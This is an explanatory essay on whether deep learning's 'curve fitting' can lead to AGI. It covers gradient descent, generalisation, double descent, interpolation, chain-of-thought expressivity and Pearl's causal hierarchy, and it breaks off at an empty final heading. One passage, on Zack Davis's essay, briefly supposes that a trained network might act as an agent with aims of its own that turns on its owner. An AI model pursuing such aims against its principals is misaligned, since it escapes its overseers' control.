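# Curve fitting and general learning: do current neural network methods offer a clear path to artificial general intelligence?

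## How neural networks are trained and what the dispute is about

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a network by adjusting its parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Statisticians call this curve fitting when they do it with simpler functions, such as a line or smooth curve drawn through measured points. Since the early 2010s, deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, has produced programs that recognise images, beat the best human players at Go and write fluent text. People disagree about whether the same methods also lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system whose cognitive abilities roughly match a human's in breadth and level. Some observe that training needs less and less human intervention and conclude that it will soon produce systems that can learn anything.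 Others answer that nobody has shown how these methods would lead to AGI.

### The remark of 2018 and the exchange of 2021

The best-known statement of the sceptical view comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award largely for his work on reasoning with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* in May 2018. A few months earlier, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) had compared deep learning to textbook exercises in curve fitting, arguing on mathematical grounds that recorded data alone are not enough to determine what would happen if someone intervened. He still told Quanta Magazine that he was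 "very impressed" by the results, because nobody had expected pure curve fitting to solve so many problems. His doubt was about what comes next, such as a robot scientist that plans its own experiments.

The same doubt came up three years later on Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. The economist Daron Acemoglu had written in the Washington Post that almost all progress in AI concerned narrow tasks and had little to do with AGI. Alexander's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* attacked the article mainly for treating AI's present harms as a reason to ignore future ones, and his readers discussed narrow tasks in the comments. One wrote that there was "no path for getting from narrow AI to superintelligence". Another thought the defensible claim was "no *known* path", and compared believers to a Stone Age man who hopes to reach a skyscraper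 by piling up rocks. A third called machine learning "just curve fitting", with human history as the curve.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander replied that the path looked "pretty straight". To him, systems such as AlphaGo and GPT seemed to consist of "a blob of learning-ability", a plan for pointing the blob at a problem, and a lot of training data. OpenAI had pointed such a blob at essays, then at music and pictures, and DeepMind had pointed one at game after game. He was not certain, though. He noted that people become good at chess after a few thousand games, while the programs needed vastly more, and he allowed that progress might get stuck, perhaps over motivation and attention.

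### What training consists of

A neural network is built from neurons. Each neuron is a small function that multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The most common choice for this function, according to *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024), is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and a deep network passes each layer's outputs to the next. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, which may number a few thousand in a demonstration program and hundreds of billions in a commercial language model.

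Training also needs a loss function, which turns the distance between the network's outputs and the right answers into a single number. The smaller the loss, the better the fit. To reduce it, engineers use gradient descent. For every parameter, a computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter alone changed slightly; the list of these rates is the gradient. Each parameter then moves a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, by a rule that *Deep Learning and Machine Learning* (2024) states in one line:

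new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the step size. The backpropagation algorithm computes the gradient for all parameters in one backward pass through the layers, which makes the method practical for very large networks. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples because going through the whole collection would take too long.

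### One step by hand

Suppose that a network is to learn to double a number. It has two neurons between input and output and only four parameters, and for an input x it computes

output = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

where max(0, …) is the ReLU. Let the starting values be w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = 0.5, and let the training example be the input 2 with the right answer 4. The two neurons give 1 and 2, so the output is 2 · 1 + 0.5 · 2 = 3. With the squared error as the loss, the loss is (3 − 4)² = 1.

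Now for the gradient. At this point the loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 · (3 − 4) = −2, so a slightly higher output would lower the loss by about twice as much. The output in turn changes with w₁ at a rate of v₁ · x = 4. Multiplying the two gives −8 as the gradient for w₁, and the same reasoning gives the other three. With a learning rate of 0.01 the step looks like this:

| Parameter | Before | Gradient | After |
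|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.5 | −8 | 0.58 |
| w₂ | 1 | −2 | 1.02 |
| v₁ | 2 | −2 | 2.02 |
| v₂ | 0.5 | −4 | 0.54 |

The network now outputs about 3.44 for the same input, and the loss has dropped from 1 to about 0.31. Training a large model means repeating this step very many times.

The tiny network also shows why engineers care about inputs that were not in the training data. For the input 3, where the right answer is 6, the output was 4.5 before the step and is about 5.17 after it, even though the step used only the number 2. Giving correct outputs on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation. The network does not generalise to −3. Both w₁ and w₂ are positive, so a negative input makes both neurons return zero, and the network outputs 0 where −6 is right. More small steps on positive numbers will not change that. The same network could double every number, including negative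 ones, if its parameters were w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1, v₁ = 2 and v₂ = −2. But training on positive numbers does not move the parameters towards those values, because other settings fit the positive examples just as well. Negative numbers are out-of-distribution for this network, which means they differ in kind from the inputs used in training.

### Training data and test data

A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, since a program that simply stored every example would reach a loss of zero. Engineers want a low average loss over all the inputs that might occur. *Learning Without Training* (2026) explains that nobody can compute this average because nobody knows the full distribution of inputs. Engineers therefore minimise the loss on the data they have and set some examples aside as test data, which they don't use to adjust the parameters. If the loss on the test data falls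 along with the training loss, the network generalises, at least to inputs of the same sort.

An exercise in *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) shows this on a small scale. A network with one layer of 21 neurons takes in images of handwritten digits, each represented as a list of 784 numbers. After 500 passes through the training data, it identifies almost 60 per cent of the test digits correctly. The book describes the process as "a simple nonlinear fitting of a high-dimensional function". This wording is close to Pearl's, but here it is an ordinary technical description, not a criticism.

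### From predicting text to a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. People do not have to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

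In his February 2026 blog post *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the whole procedure into 200 lines of code and wrote that "everything else is just efficiency". His model processes names one character at a time. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, the model has 4,192 parameters and 32,000 names to learn from. There are 27 possible symbols, so blind guessing gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps, each on a single name, the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to giving the right symbol a probability of roughly 9 per cent instead of under 4.

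A pretrained model has broad knowledge, but it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a reward signal instead of from given answers. For example, the model produces several answers to a mathematics problem, a checking program or a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and gradient descent makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), this stage is meant to match the model to human preferences and strengthen particular skills such as mathematical reasoning and tool use.

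In games such as chess, the reward may come only at the end, and a win or loss does not show which moves were good. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes how researchers get round this. They train the network to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimates from a few moves later as the targets for its earlier ones. Learning to act well then becomes largely a prediction problem, so researchers can define a loss and use its gradient to train the network.

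The results of reinforcement learning on language models also depend heavily on earlier training. Many developers now add a "mid-training" stage, which continues next-token prediction on selected mathematics, science and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this stage usually uses 100 to 500 billion tokens. The book cites the OctoThinker study, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed entirely on Meta's Llama. The book attributes the difference to the earlier training data, saying that the Qwen model already corrected its own mistakes occasionally and the reward could strengthen that behavior.

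Developers normally freeze a network's parameters once training ends. In-context learning is doing a new task from examples or feedback in the input, without changing the parameters. Continual learning is gaining lasting knowledge and skill after training, without losing the old. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds in-context learning in current models but no continual learning. A chat product that seems to remember its user typically keeps notes outside the model and inserts them into later inputs.

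### The two arguments and three separate questions

People who expect AGI from these methods argue roughly that one general procedure now masters tasks that used to require separate programs and years of expert work, and that each generation needs less human input. They conclude that if this continues, there will soon be systems that can learn any skill.

Their opponents reply that each success so far comes from fitting a function to data or rewards for a particular range of tasks. They argue that no theory, recipe or reliable trend yet leads from these successes to a system that learns new skills as widely and efficiently as a person does, so the expectation that current methods will produce one is still only a hope.

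Much of the dispute comes from treating three separate questions as one: how a system is trained, what it can do once trained, and whether continuing with the same methods will lead to AGI.

There is little dispute about the training procedure. It is gradient descent on a loss, and "curve fitting" or "next-token prediction" describes it fairly. Lin lists "just next-token predictors" as a misconception, but accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism and objects only when people treat it as a complete explanation.

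Finding out what a trained system can do takes experiments, but critics often judge it from a description of its training alone. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for concluding that a system must lack some ability because its operations are only statistics or linear algebra. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) makes a related point by imagining two models, one of which can answer questions about baseball history but cannot explain how to whisk an egg. Both predict tokens, so that fact cannot explain why they differ. Rothschild distinguishes the slow adjustment of parameters during training from the fast processing of the finished network, which may work quite differently. Pearl's case is harder to dismiss on these grounds because he offers a mathematical argument that the training procedure limits what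 a system can do, and that argument has to be answered on its merits.

A neural network's abilities also depend on the tools it can use. Lin cites GeneGPT, a program that lets a language model query public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A sceptic may fairly point out that people built the databases and the means of querying them.

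The dispute about AGI is over what current methods will lead to, so their present ability does not settle it. Pearl admired what curve fitting had achieved but thought it would fall short of AGI. Alexander thought the path to AGI was straight, despite listing serious weaknesses in the systems of 2021. A 2018 LessWrong post, *deep learning deeper flaws*, took a middle position. Its author expected the next breakthroughs to come from some kind of neural network but thought several of the sceptics' objections were a long way from being overcome.

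Much of the dispute also depends on what counts as "more of the same". If it means current methods with more data and computing power, the claim is bold and fairly easy to test. If it includes every later invention that still trains a network by gradient descent, the claim is much safer but implies much less about how near AGI is. Alexander himself expected that motivation and attention might require "real paradigm-shifting advances". Mid-training is hard to classify because it keeps the old loss function and changes only the choice of text, yet according to the OctoThinker result it can determine whether the next stage of training works at all.

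## What curve fitting means

People who use "curve fitting" as a criticism are usually claiming that the trained network cannot generalize far beyond its training examples, not just describing how it was trained.

Curve fitting means searching a family of functions f_θ for the parameters θ that give the lowest loss on a set of example pairs (x, y). The loss depends on the function's values only at the example inputs, so it does not directly constrain the function elsewhere.

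### Five points on a parabola

Take y = x² at the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where the outputs are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The plainest fit joins these points with straight pieces, and a network with four ReLU neurons can do it exactly:

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 2 · max(0, x − 1) + 2 · max(0, −x − 1)

The first two terms together give the size of x without its sign. The last two are zero between −1 and 1 and make the line steeper beyond. On the five examples the loss is zero. On other inputs the results look like this:

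| Input | Fitted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 10 | 28 | 100 |

A system that had found the rule "multiply x by itself" would give 100 for the input 10, but the network extends the last straight segment of its curve.

More examples from the same range improve the fit only within that range. With a point at every tenth between −2 and 2, the largest error inside the range falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, but the fitted value at 10 only rises from 28 to 35.2. Adding still more points cannot raise it past 36, because the last piece approaches the parabola's tangent at 2, which reaches 36 at the input 10.

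Smooth curves can also pass through the five points. The formula x² + c · x(x² − 1)(x² − 4) does so for any number c, because the added part is zero at each of the five inputs. With c = 0 it is the parabola. With c = 1 it gives about −1.03 at 1.5 and 95,140 at 10. Which function a learner produces therefore depends on more than the data. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to one function over others that fit the same data equally well. Here much of that bias comes from the choice of ReLU neurons.

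Large ReLU networks work in the same way with more inputs. Freeborn (2026) explains in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Freeborn trained a network with two hidden layers of 24 neurons on 262,144 points describing a landscape with a peak and a crater, and the plotted result is a surface of small flat patches. Freeborn concludes, "Taken literally, neural networks really are sophisticated curve fitters." The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, is also a function whose parameters engineers fit to examples, but it does not consist of flat patches, because it multiplies numbers computed from one part of a text by numbers computed from another.

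### What universal approximation guarantees

Optimists sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved in several versions around 1990. According to the theorem, some network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function on a bounded region, including its edges, to within any margin of error, however small, everywhere in the region. Matching the parabola between −2 and 2 to within 0.0001 requires about 200 straight pieces.

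The theorem does not limit the size of the network, which may be impossibly large when there are many inputs. A deep network may need far fewer neurons than a network with one layer if the function is built up from small parts that each depend on only a few inputs. The theorem also does not guarantee that gradient descent would find the right parameters from a limited number of examples. It does not cover inputs outside the region either, so a network can match the parabola almost perfectly between −2 and 2 and still give 36 at 10.

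Polynomials have a similar guarantee, which Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885, and nobody takes this as a sign that polynomials will lead to AGI. The universal approximation theorem therefore gives little support to optimism about AGI from neural networks. It does rule out the crude objection that some continuous functions on a bounded region are too complicated for any neural network to approximate.

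### Why theorists expected large networks to overfit

A function with too much freedom can fit the noise in its data. If the five outputs contained small measurement errors, a flexible enough curve would pass through every wrong value and swing up and down between them. Statisticians call this overfitting, and the usual remedy was to keep the family of functions small.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this advice. The theory centres on capacity, which measures how flexibly a family of functions can fit any labels. Straight lines have low capacity, and the family of all polynomials has infinite capacity. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed in 1971 that finite capacity is necessary and sufficient for a general guarantee that a family's training error will be close to its error on new data. Lower capacity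 gives a stronger guarantee. But a family that is too simple misses real patterns, so engineers looked for a middle course, often by penalising complexity, which is called regularisation.

Modern networks often have far more parameters than training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, so there was no relationship between images and labels to learn. Popular networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but inevitably did badly on test images. With the true labels, the same networks did well on both training and test images.

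This result means that the classical explanation cannot be rescued by supposing that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of the functions a large network could represent, because such a part could not have fitted random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of regularisation: adding altered copies of the images, penalising large weights and disabling random neurons during training. Accuracy on test images fell only slightly. This counts against a reader's suggestion, in the discussion of an essay by Zack Davis described below, that deep learning works because of built-in regularisation such as disabling neurons.

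In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a pattern, called double descent, that many textbooks had not led people to expect. They increased the capacity of several kinds of model step by step and measured the error on test data. The error first fell and then rose, as the classical account predicts, until the models were just large enough to fit all the training data. Beyond that point it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the methods involved, the second fall disappears when capacity is measured better, but they did not address deep learning.

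These results are consistent with the classical theorem. Low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any data, but a high-capacity method may still do well on the particular data found in the real world. The experiments show that even when a network could have memorised its training data, a perfect fit does not prove that it merely memorised them.

### Simplicity as an explanation

Many functions fit the training data perfectly, yet training tends to arrive at one that also works on new data. Most proposed explanations involve an inductive bias towards simple functions. Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for linear models with at least as many parameters as examples. In these models, gradient descent picks the perfect fit whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Mikhail Belkin suggested a broader principle of choosing the smoothest function that fits the data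 perfectly.

Such a principle would reject the formula with c = 1 in the parabola example, because it swings widely between the points. But it would not necessarily pick x², because the straight pieces don't swing widely either, and they give 28 at the input 10. A bias towards smooth functions can explain good results near the examples without giving any reason to expect that the network has found the underlying rule.

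Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more general objection. The classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole family of functions, whereas the new explanations concern the simplicity of a single function, and they know of no theorem that connects the latter to generalisation. The simplicity of a single function also depends on how it is written. The family sin(αx), for example, looks simple because it has only one adjustable parameter, yet its capacity is infinite. They conclude that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

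The assumption is that the patterns in the data suit the networks' bias. There is good evidence that they do for images and text, because networks trained on them generalise well to new examples of the same sort. These results do not establish the much larger claim that the same bias suits every task a person can learn.

### Inside and outside the data

Critics often describe the limit of curve fitting in terms of interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation here means predicting outputs for inputs that lie between the training examples, and extrapolation means predicting them for inputs outside that range. (Statisticians also use "interpolation" to mean a perfect fit to the training data.) In the parabola example, the network interpolates at 1.5 and extrapolates at 10, and it is much more accurate at 1.5.

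With many inputs it is less obvious what "between" means. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard geometrical definition, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. The paper cites a theorem that if points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, then as d grows, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020)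 had already made the same observation, explaining that most of the volume of a high-dimensional object lies near its boundary.

Balestriero and colleagues also checked whether the test images fall inside the hull once a network has turned them into internal numbers. Their network represented each image by 512 numbers and had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. With ten of these numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the ImageNet test images lay inside the hull. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and to 1 per cent with 30. Since such networks perform very well, the researchers concluded that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time and that the usual distinction is a poor guide to how well a network will generalise.

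In reply, other researchers point to the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data occupy a curved, low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible inputs. On an arc drawn on paper, the middle lies between the two ends along the arc, but it is off the straight line joining them and so outside their convex hull. Similarly, a test image can lie between training images along the surface but outside their convex hull in the full space.

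Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. A second network compressed the activity of the 128 neurons in the last layer before the decision into a few numbers, then rebuilt it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the first network's accuracy, and with so few dimensions the great majority of test images lay inside the hull. The more accurate networks needed fewer numbers.

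But compression can misrepresent which points lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods of dimension reduction to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner lies outside the hull of the others, but in the flattened pictures corners appeared to lie inside it. This objection applies less to Bonnasse-Gahot's compression, which keeps what the network needs for its decisions. Still, in four dimensions tens of thousands of training images will surround nearly any new image of the same kind, so knowing that an image is inside the hull is not very informative. Bonnasse-Gahot agrees that the hull is not the right test. Closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better, and the relationship was strongest in the best networks.

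Freeborn thinks that both accounts are probably right: most predictions lie outside the hull in the full space but on or near the learned surface. He adds that networks are probably poor at going beyond that surface. As one example, he cites the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of deep learning, who trained a small network on even numbers to return its input unchanged. It succeeded on other even numbers close by and failed on odd ones. Although 7 lies between 6 and 8 on the number line, if the inputs are binary digits, every even number ends in 0 and none of the training examples end in 1. Whether an input lies "between" the examples depends on how the network represents it, so geometry alone could not settle the dispute.

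### Two readings of "just curve fitting"

The phrase "just curve fitting" may describe only how a neural network is trained. In that sense, it applies to every network trained by gradient descent, so it cannot show that a particular network will fail at a particular task. The phrase may also mean that a trained network can only interpolate between examples it has already seen. This is an empirical claim, which may be true of some networks and tasks and false of others. The claim that networks learn only associations, never causes, is separate and has its own arguments.

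François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, defends the second reading in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes deep learning models as large parametric curves, and LLMs as databases of facts and small programs that can also blend what they hold. He says these models generalise locally, to inputs much like the training data, and fail on anything truly new. In his example, a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of additions reaches very high accuracy but never 100 per cent. He argues that this is because it interpolates between sums it has seen instead of learning to carry digits. He also reports about 70 per cent accuracy for LLMs that add without running code.

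Such figures describe particular models at a particular time, and later models may do better. But Chollet expects the failure to last. He argues that a trained network is a fixed chain of smooth geometrical transformations, which suits recognizing patterns but is a very poor fit for exact step-by-step procedures. Researchers can test this by looking inside trained networks. But the argument also depends on how the network is used, particularly whether it runs once or many times.

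### What the word "just" leaves out

In *"Deep Learning" Is Function Approximation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the programmer Zack Davis (2024) took up the first reading. He avoids the usual vocabulary and calls neural networks "multi-layer parameterized graphical function approximators". He wanted to correct readers who picture training as something like breeding an animal that might turn on its owner. The textbooks he had been reading treat deep learning as a branch of statistics.

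One of Davis's examples is a program that learned to play Atari video games, which Mnih and colleagues presented in 2013. It used Q-learning, a method about two decades older that keeps a table of the expected score for each action in each situation. A table is useless for a game like Pong, where the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles vary continuously, because the same situation almost never comes up twice. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which gives similar values for similar situations. Described this way, Davis writes, the result sounds much less like a brain that evolved to play games. But he cannot rule out a fitted function that acts as an agent with aims of its own, because functions are so general.

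In the discussion below the essay, the pseudonymous writer Gwern accused Davis of what amounts to the Redescription Fallacy. He argued that a program is just a list of bits and a tiger just a set of atoms, and that a description that applies to everything does not rule anything out. Davis answered that he was writing for people who had not yet read the textbooks, and that he had never meant to suggest that mathematics is harmless.

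Gwern's objection is sound about abilities, since squaring a number is also a function. Any limit on a network has to come from the examples, the inductive bias and the available computing power, and another commenter found a gap in Davis's account on this point.

This commenter compared two problems. In the first, called sparse parity, the input is a string of zeros and ones, and the answer depends on a few fixed positions that the learner does not know. The answer is 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. If the positions are the first, third and ninth, the string 101000001 gives 1. A tiny circuit can compute this, but when a small share of the answers in the examples are wrong, computer scientists believe that finding the positions takes an exponential amount of computation, and neural networks do badly at it. The second problem is to predict a protein's shape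 from the sequence of its building blocks. Hundreds of scientists failed to solve it over several decades, and neural networks learned to do it well. The commenter asked for a notion of simplicity by which the first problem is complicated and the second simple. Without one, the theory of curve fitting cannot predict which problems networks will master.

Davis suggested that parity may be harder than it sounds and protein folding easier, since evolution had to find sequences that fold reliably. Parity is hard partly because a learner that has found two of the three positions still does no better than chance, since the missing bit flips the answer half the time. Gradient descent relies on small improvements, and there are almost none until the learner has found all three.

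### Running a fitted function on its own output

Parity also shows how much changes when a fitted function runs repeatedly. Consider a network with two ReLU neurons and two inputs, a and b:

g(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

For zeros and ones, g gives 0 if the inputs are equal and 1 if they differ, so four examples cover every case. To process a string, we start with 0, feed it into g together with the first bit, feed the result back in with the second bit, and so on. For the string 1011 the results are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the final 1 is correct because the string contains three ones, an odd number. The procedure works even for a string of a million bits, which resembles none of the four examples the network fitted, because the input at each step is one of those four.

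The same holds for Chollet's example. One column of a long addition involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 possible cases. A network that fits all 200 can add numbers of any length if something applies it column by column. Training only fitted the network to those cases, yet the whole system carries out an exact algorithm. In this small case, people designed the loop and chose what each step passes to the next.

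LLMs have such a loop. They produce one token, add it to the text and run again on the result. When a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, called chain-of-thought, it can store partial results in the text and use them later. The chain of transformations that Chollet describes has a fixed length for each token, but the total chain grows with every token the model writes.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out what writing intermediate steps adds to a transformer's expressive power, meaning the range of problems that some setting of its parameters would solve. A transformer that must answer immediately does the same number of sequential steps however long the input is. Under standard assumptions in the theory of computation, it therefore cannot solve some quite simple problems, such as deciding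 whether a route exists between two points in a network. With a number of intermediate steps proportional to the length of the input, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed, finite memory. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of that length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation. The proofs make some assumptions about the network's design and numerical precision.

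These results undercut the argument that a function can't carry out step-by-step procedures just because it is fitted. But like the universal approximation theorem, they concern what some setting of the parameters could do, and training may never find that setting. Small errors also add up. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 100 steps is error-free only about 37 per cent of the time, unless the system notices and corrects its mistakes.

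What training finds depends in turn on the examples. Gradient descent can barely start to learn sparse parity from examples that give only strings and final answers. If the examples also show which positions matter and the running result after each one, the network only has to learn the four cases above, but whoever wrote the examples has already done the hard part, which is finding those positions.

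## Whether fitting data can yield knowledge of causes

Examples from a wider range might help a network that fits a parabola badly outside its training range, but Pearl's objection to curve fitting applies even to a network with unlimited data and perfect predictions. He gave Quanta Magazine the example of a barometer, which falls before a storm. Algebra has no way to express that the storm causes the barometer to fall and not the reverse, since an equation reads the same in both directions. A network could learn to forecast storms from weather records, but the records alone do not show whether pushing the needle up would prevent one.

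### Three levels of questions

Pearl sorts such questions into three levels. Association concerns how seeing one thing should change our expectations of another, such as what a symptom suggests about a disease. Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache.

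*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) makes the levels precise by describing the world as a set of mechanisms. Each mechanism determines one variable from other variables and unrecorded background factors. Intervening to set X to 1, written do(X = 1), means replacing X's usual mechanism with the fixed value 1 and leaving every other mechanism unchanged.

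Two simple models show why this matters. In model A, a fair coin sets X, and Y copies X. In model B, a hidden fair coin sets both X and Y, and neither affects the other.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How often both are 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How often both are 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that Y = 1 after forcing X to 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A network trained to predict Y from X reaches zero loss under both model A and model B by outputting X. A billion more observations would not show which model produced the data, but a few experiments would. If someone forces X to 1 ten times, Y is always 1 in model A, while in model B the probability of this is 1 in 1,024.

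### A drug that looks helpful

Bareinboim and colleagues give a more realistic example. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and no other patients do. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and withhold it from the rest. About 74 per cent of treated patients survive, against 32 per cent of untreated ones, so a network trained on these patients' records would correctly predict better survival for treated patients.

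Yet only 25 per cent of patients would survive if all of them took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if none did. The drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Treated patients do well mainly because doctors tend to give the drug to resistant ones.

An analyst can get the right answer from the same records if she knows that only blood pressure and chance affect which patients the doctors treat. She can then compare treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure. Among those with high blood pressure, all treated patients and 70 per cent of untreated ones survive. Among the others, about 2 per cent of treated patients and 31 per cent of untreated ones survive. About 24 per cent of all patients have high blood pressure, and weighting the two groups by their size gives the correct survival rates of 25 per cent with treatment and 40 per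 cent without. But she can't confirm from the records that the doctors choose this way.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are normal. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, data from one level are almost never enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost never" means that a set of mechanisms drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The proof assumes a finite number of variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

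Associations in data alone never determine the effects of interventions. Whenever variables are correlated, a rival model in which one hidden factor sets all of them, as in model B, can reproduce the data. If no variable depends on another, one can still construct a rival with a dependence that does not show up in the observations. More data and computing power do not rule out these rivals.

Experiments leave questions open too. Suppose that a trial assigns a treatment at random and half the patients recover with or without it. Perhaps the treatment does nothing. Or perhaps half the patients recover only with it and the other half only without it. The trial gives the same result either way. A patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway if the treatment does nothing, but would have lived without it in the other case. No trial can tell these cases apart, because nobody can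 both treat and not treat the same patient. (Model A is one of the rare exceptions at this level: once experiments have shown that Y always copies X, they have also settled what Y would have been.)

The theorem rules out drawing causal conclusions from data alone. The researchers warn against reading it as a general ban on causal conclusions. Much of their field consists of working out which conclusions follow from data plus a stated assumption, such as the one about the doctors.

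### Fitted functions and models

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that neural networks cannot get round the theorem, even though they can approximate any continuous function. The paper defines a neural causal model, which uses a separate network for each mechanism and random numbers for the hidden factors. For any set of mechanisms covered by the theorem, some neural causal model gives exactly the right answers at all three levels. But a neural causal model trained only on observations may still be wrong about interventions, because many such models fit the observations equally well. The same difficulty arose with the five points on the parabola, but here extra observations do not help, however many there are.

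Xia and colleagues then build assumptions into the model as a causal diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others. Their algorithm uses gradient descent to work out whether the diagram and the data together determine an effect, and estimates the effect if they do. The obstacle to causal knowledge is therefore missing information, not gradient descent. In their method, people supply that information by drawing the diagram.

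Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist who also works at the University of California, Los Angeles, similarly distinguishes fitting functions from reasoning with models. In one of his examples, someone lifts a lever by blowing air into a balloon. A function fitted to measurements can predict the lever's height from the amount of air. It can't predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, but a model of the mechanism can. Engineers could add pinching as another input and collect more data, but the function would have to grow with every new contingency.

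Part of Darwiche's worry, then, is that a function of practical size may not cover all the situations that a compact model can handle. He was impressed by how many tasks had turned out to need only a fitted function, and he wanted researchers to combine functions with models. His example was AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with older methods for searching through possible moves.

### Data that contain experiments

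Concluding from the theorem that neural networks cannot learn causes requires the further assumption that they only ever receive observations. Pearl included this condition in *The Book of Why* (2018). In a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, he wrote that deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions as long as they use "only rung-one data" (data at the level of association) and have no causal model.

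Many systems do not meet that condition. Reinforcement learning lets a program act and see the result, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place it at the level of intervention. A more recent version of their chart, in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), gives multi-armed bandits as the example for that level. In these problems, a program learns which of several options gives the highest reward by trying them. A language model also intervenes when it changes a line of code and runs the program again.

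Even text that a network reads passively contains reports of interventions. For example, the sentence "When the engineer set X to 1 by hand, Y came up 0" would rule out model A. To predict such sentences well, a network needs to capture what happens under intervention as well as what people usually observe. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that reading about an experiment instead of running it does not turn its results into observational data.

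This answers the simple version of Pearl's argument, but only for causal facts that people have already found and written down. It leaves open whether a network can learn to find new ones.

### Learning to experiment by imitation

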